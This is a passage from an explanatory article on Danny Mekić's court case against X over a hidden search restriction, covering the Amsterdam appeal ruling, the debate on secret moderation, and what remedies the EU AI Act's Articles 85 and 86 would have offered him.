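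X went back to court to stop the penalty because it feared a precedent, Universiteit Leiden reported in March 2025. The district court upheld the penalty, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and the dispute over those parts went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, their expert opinion for that case, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos rated the risk of users evading moderation as limited.

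The Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges read the unredacted notes and assessed X's objections part by part. X could not explain how showing Mekić the labels for unsuitable content would help anyone get around its systems. The advertising labels gave only a level of reliability, not the logic behind them, and some of the spam labels were out of date. The court allowed X to withhold employees' names and to give Mekić only the dates of automated actions, since the exact times could show bot makers how fast X's defences react.

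Two members of parliament called the ruling historic and asked the government whether every user now had the same right. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, replied as state secretary for justice that the ruling applied the existing right of access and did not reinterpret it, although she accepted that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. She left compliance to the parties. The members had also asked about reports that X had tried to impose a gag order on Mekić, which she said she could not verify. Her reading of the law is probably correct, but the ruling did change the burden on companies, which can no longer redact whole categories of information just by labelling them trade secrets.

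### The trouble with secret measures

Mekić told Universiteit Leiden (2025) that platforms prefer users not to know about a restriction, because users who know can complain or go to court: "These platforms would rather quietly go about their business." He found out about his own restriction only because other people searched for him and told him, and someone with few followers might not have noticed.

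Leerssen adds that Mekić was lucky in the type of restriction he faced, because anyone can test whether an account appears in a search. A user whose posts are only ranked lower in other people's feeds can hardly prove it. The refusal of Mekić's blacklist request shows this difficulty, because he needed evidence of the list before he could see it. For such cases, Leerssen looks to regulators, auditors and researchers with access to the platform's data.

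Techdirt, an American technology blog, objected that a duty to notify users abolishes the shadow ban, which works by leaving trolls to waste their time posting to nobody. Once they know about the restriction, they will complain or open new accounts. This fairly explains why platforms like shadow bans, but it assumes that the platform has correctly identified a troll, whereas Mekić was sharing the news. The DSA's duty to notify already exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, and this exemption covers much of the spam for which secrecy is most useful. Leerssen, who has also worried about the burden of explaining every decision, considers excessive transparency a distant problem while so many platforms explain too little.

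Platforms may respond more to money than to principle. Leerssen mentions that the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche won €27,279 from Meta over hidden restrictions, under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The European Commission has since fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for other breaches. According to ACM's *First fine for non-compliance with the DSA*, the breaches included X's misleading blue checkmarks and the lack of transparency in its advertising repository. Mekić had used X's advertising data to expose the Commission's own campaign, and by mid-November 2023 he noted that the reports seemed to have vanished.

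### What the AI Act would have offered him

Mekić has not compared these remedies with those in the AI Act, but his dispute is a useful test of the Act's remedies. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been infringed may complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not personally affected. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not oblige it to investigate, reach a decision or report back. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority must inform complainants of the outcome, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. Dutch administrative law narrows this gap somewhat because, as ACM pointed out in its letter, people with a direct interest can object when an authority refuses to act.

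Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the main elements of the decision itself. It applies only if the person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It goes further than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in that it also covers decisions an official or manager takes on the basis of the system's output, so a company cannot avoid explaining a decision by pointing out that a human made it.

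However, it would not have helped Mekić, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary social media moderation. X's filter may not even count as AI, since the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and the judge described a system that selected posts by particular words. That made no difference under the GDPR, because a machine had made the decision and the decision hurt him.

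Article 86 is more promising for a rejected job applicant, but the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, and it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before then. Unlike the DSA and the GDPR, the Act contains no right to compensation, so victims must use general liability law or those two regulations. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over infringements of the Act, which may suit people who lack Mekić's legal training and his patience for years of litigation.

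Most people will therefore depend on the supervisors. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025, and a Dutch bill of 2026 names ten. This lets authorities that already know a sector supervise the AI used in it, but a complainant must first work out which of the ten is responsible. The timing matters more, because until the bill is in force, someone who complains about an AI system risks the same refusal Mekić received from ACM in March 2024. ACM had already been provisionally designated under the DSA but could not act without the national law.
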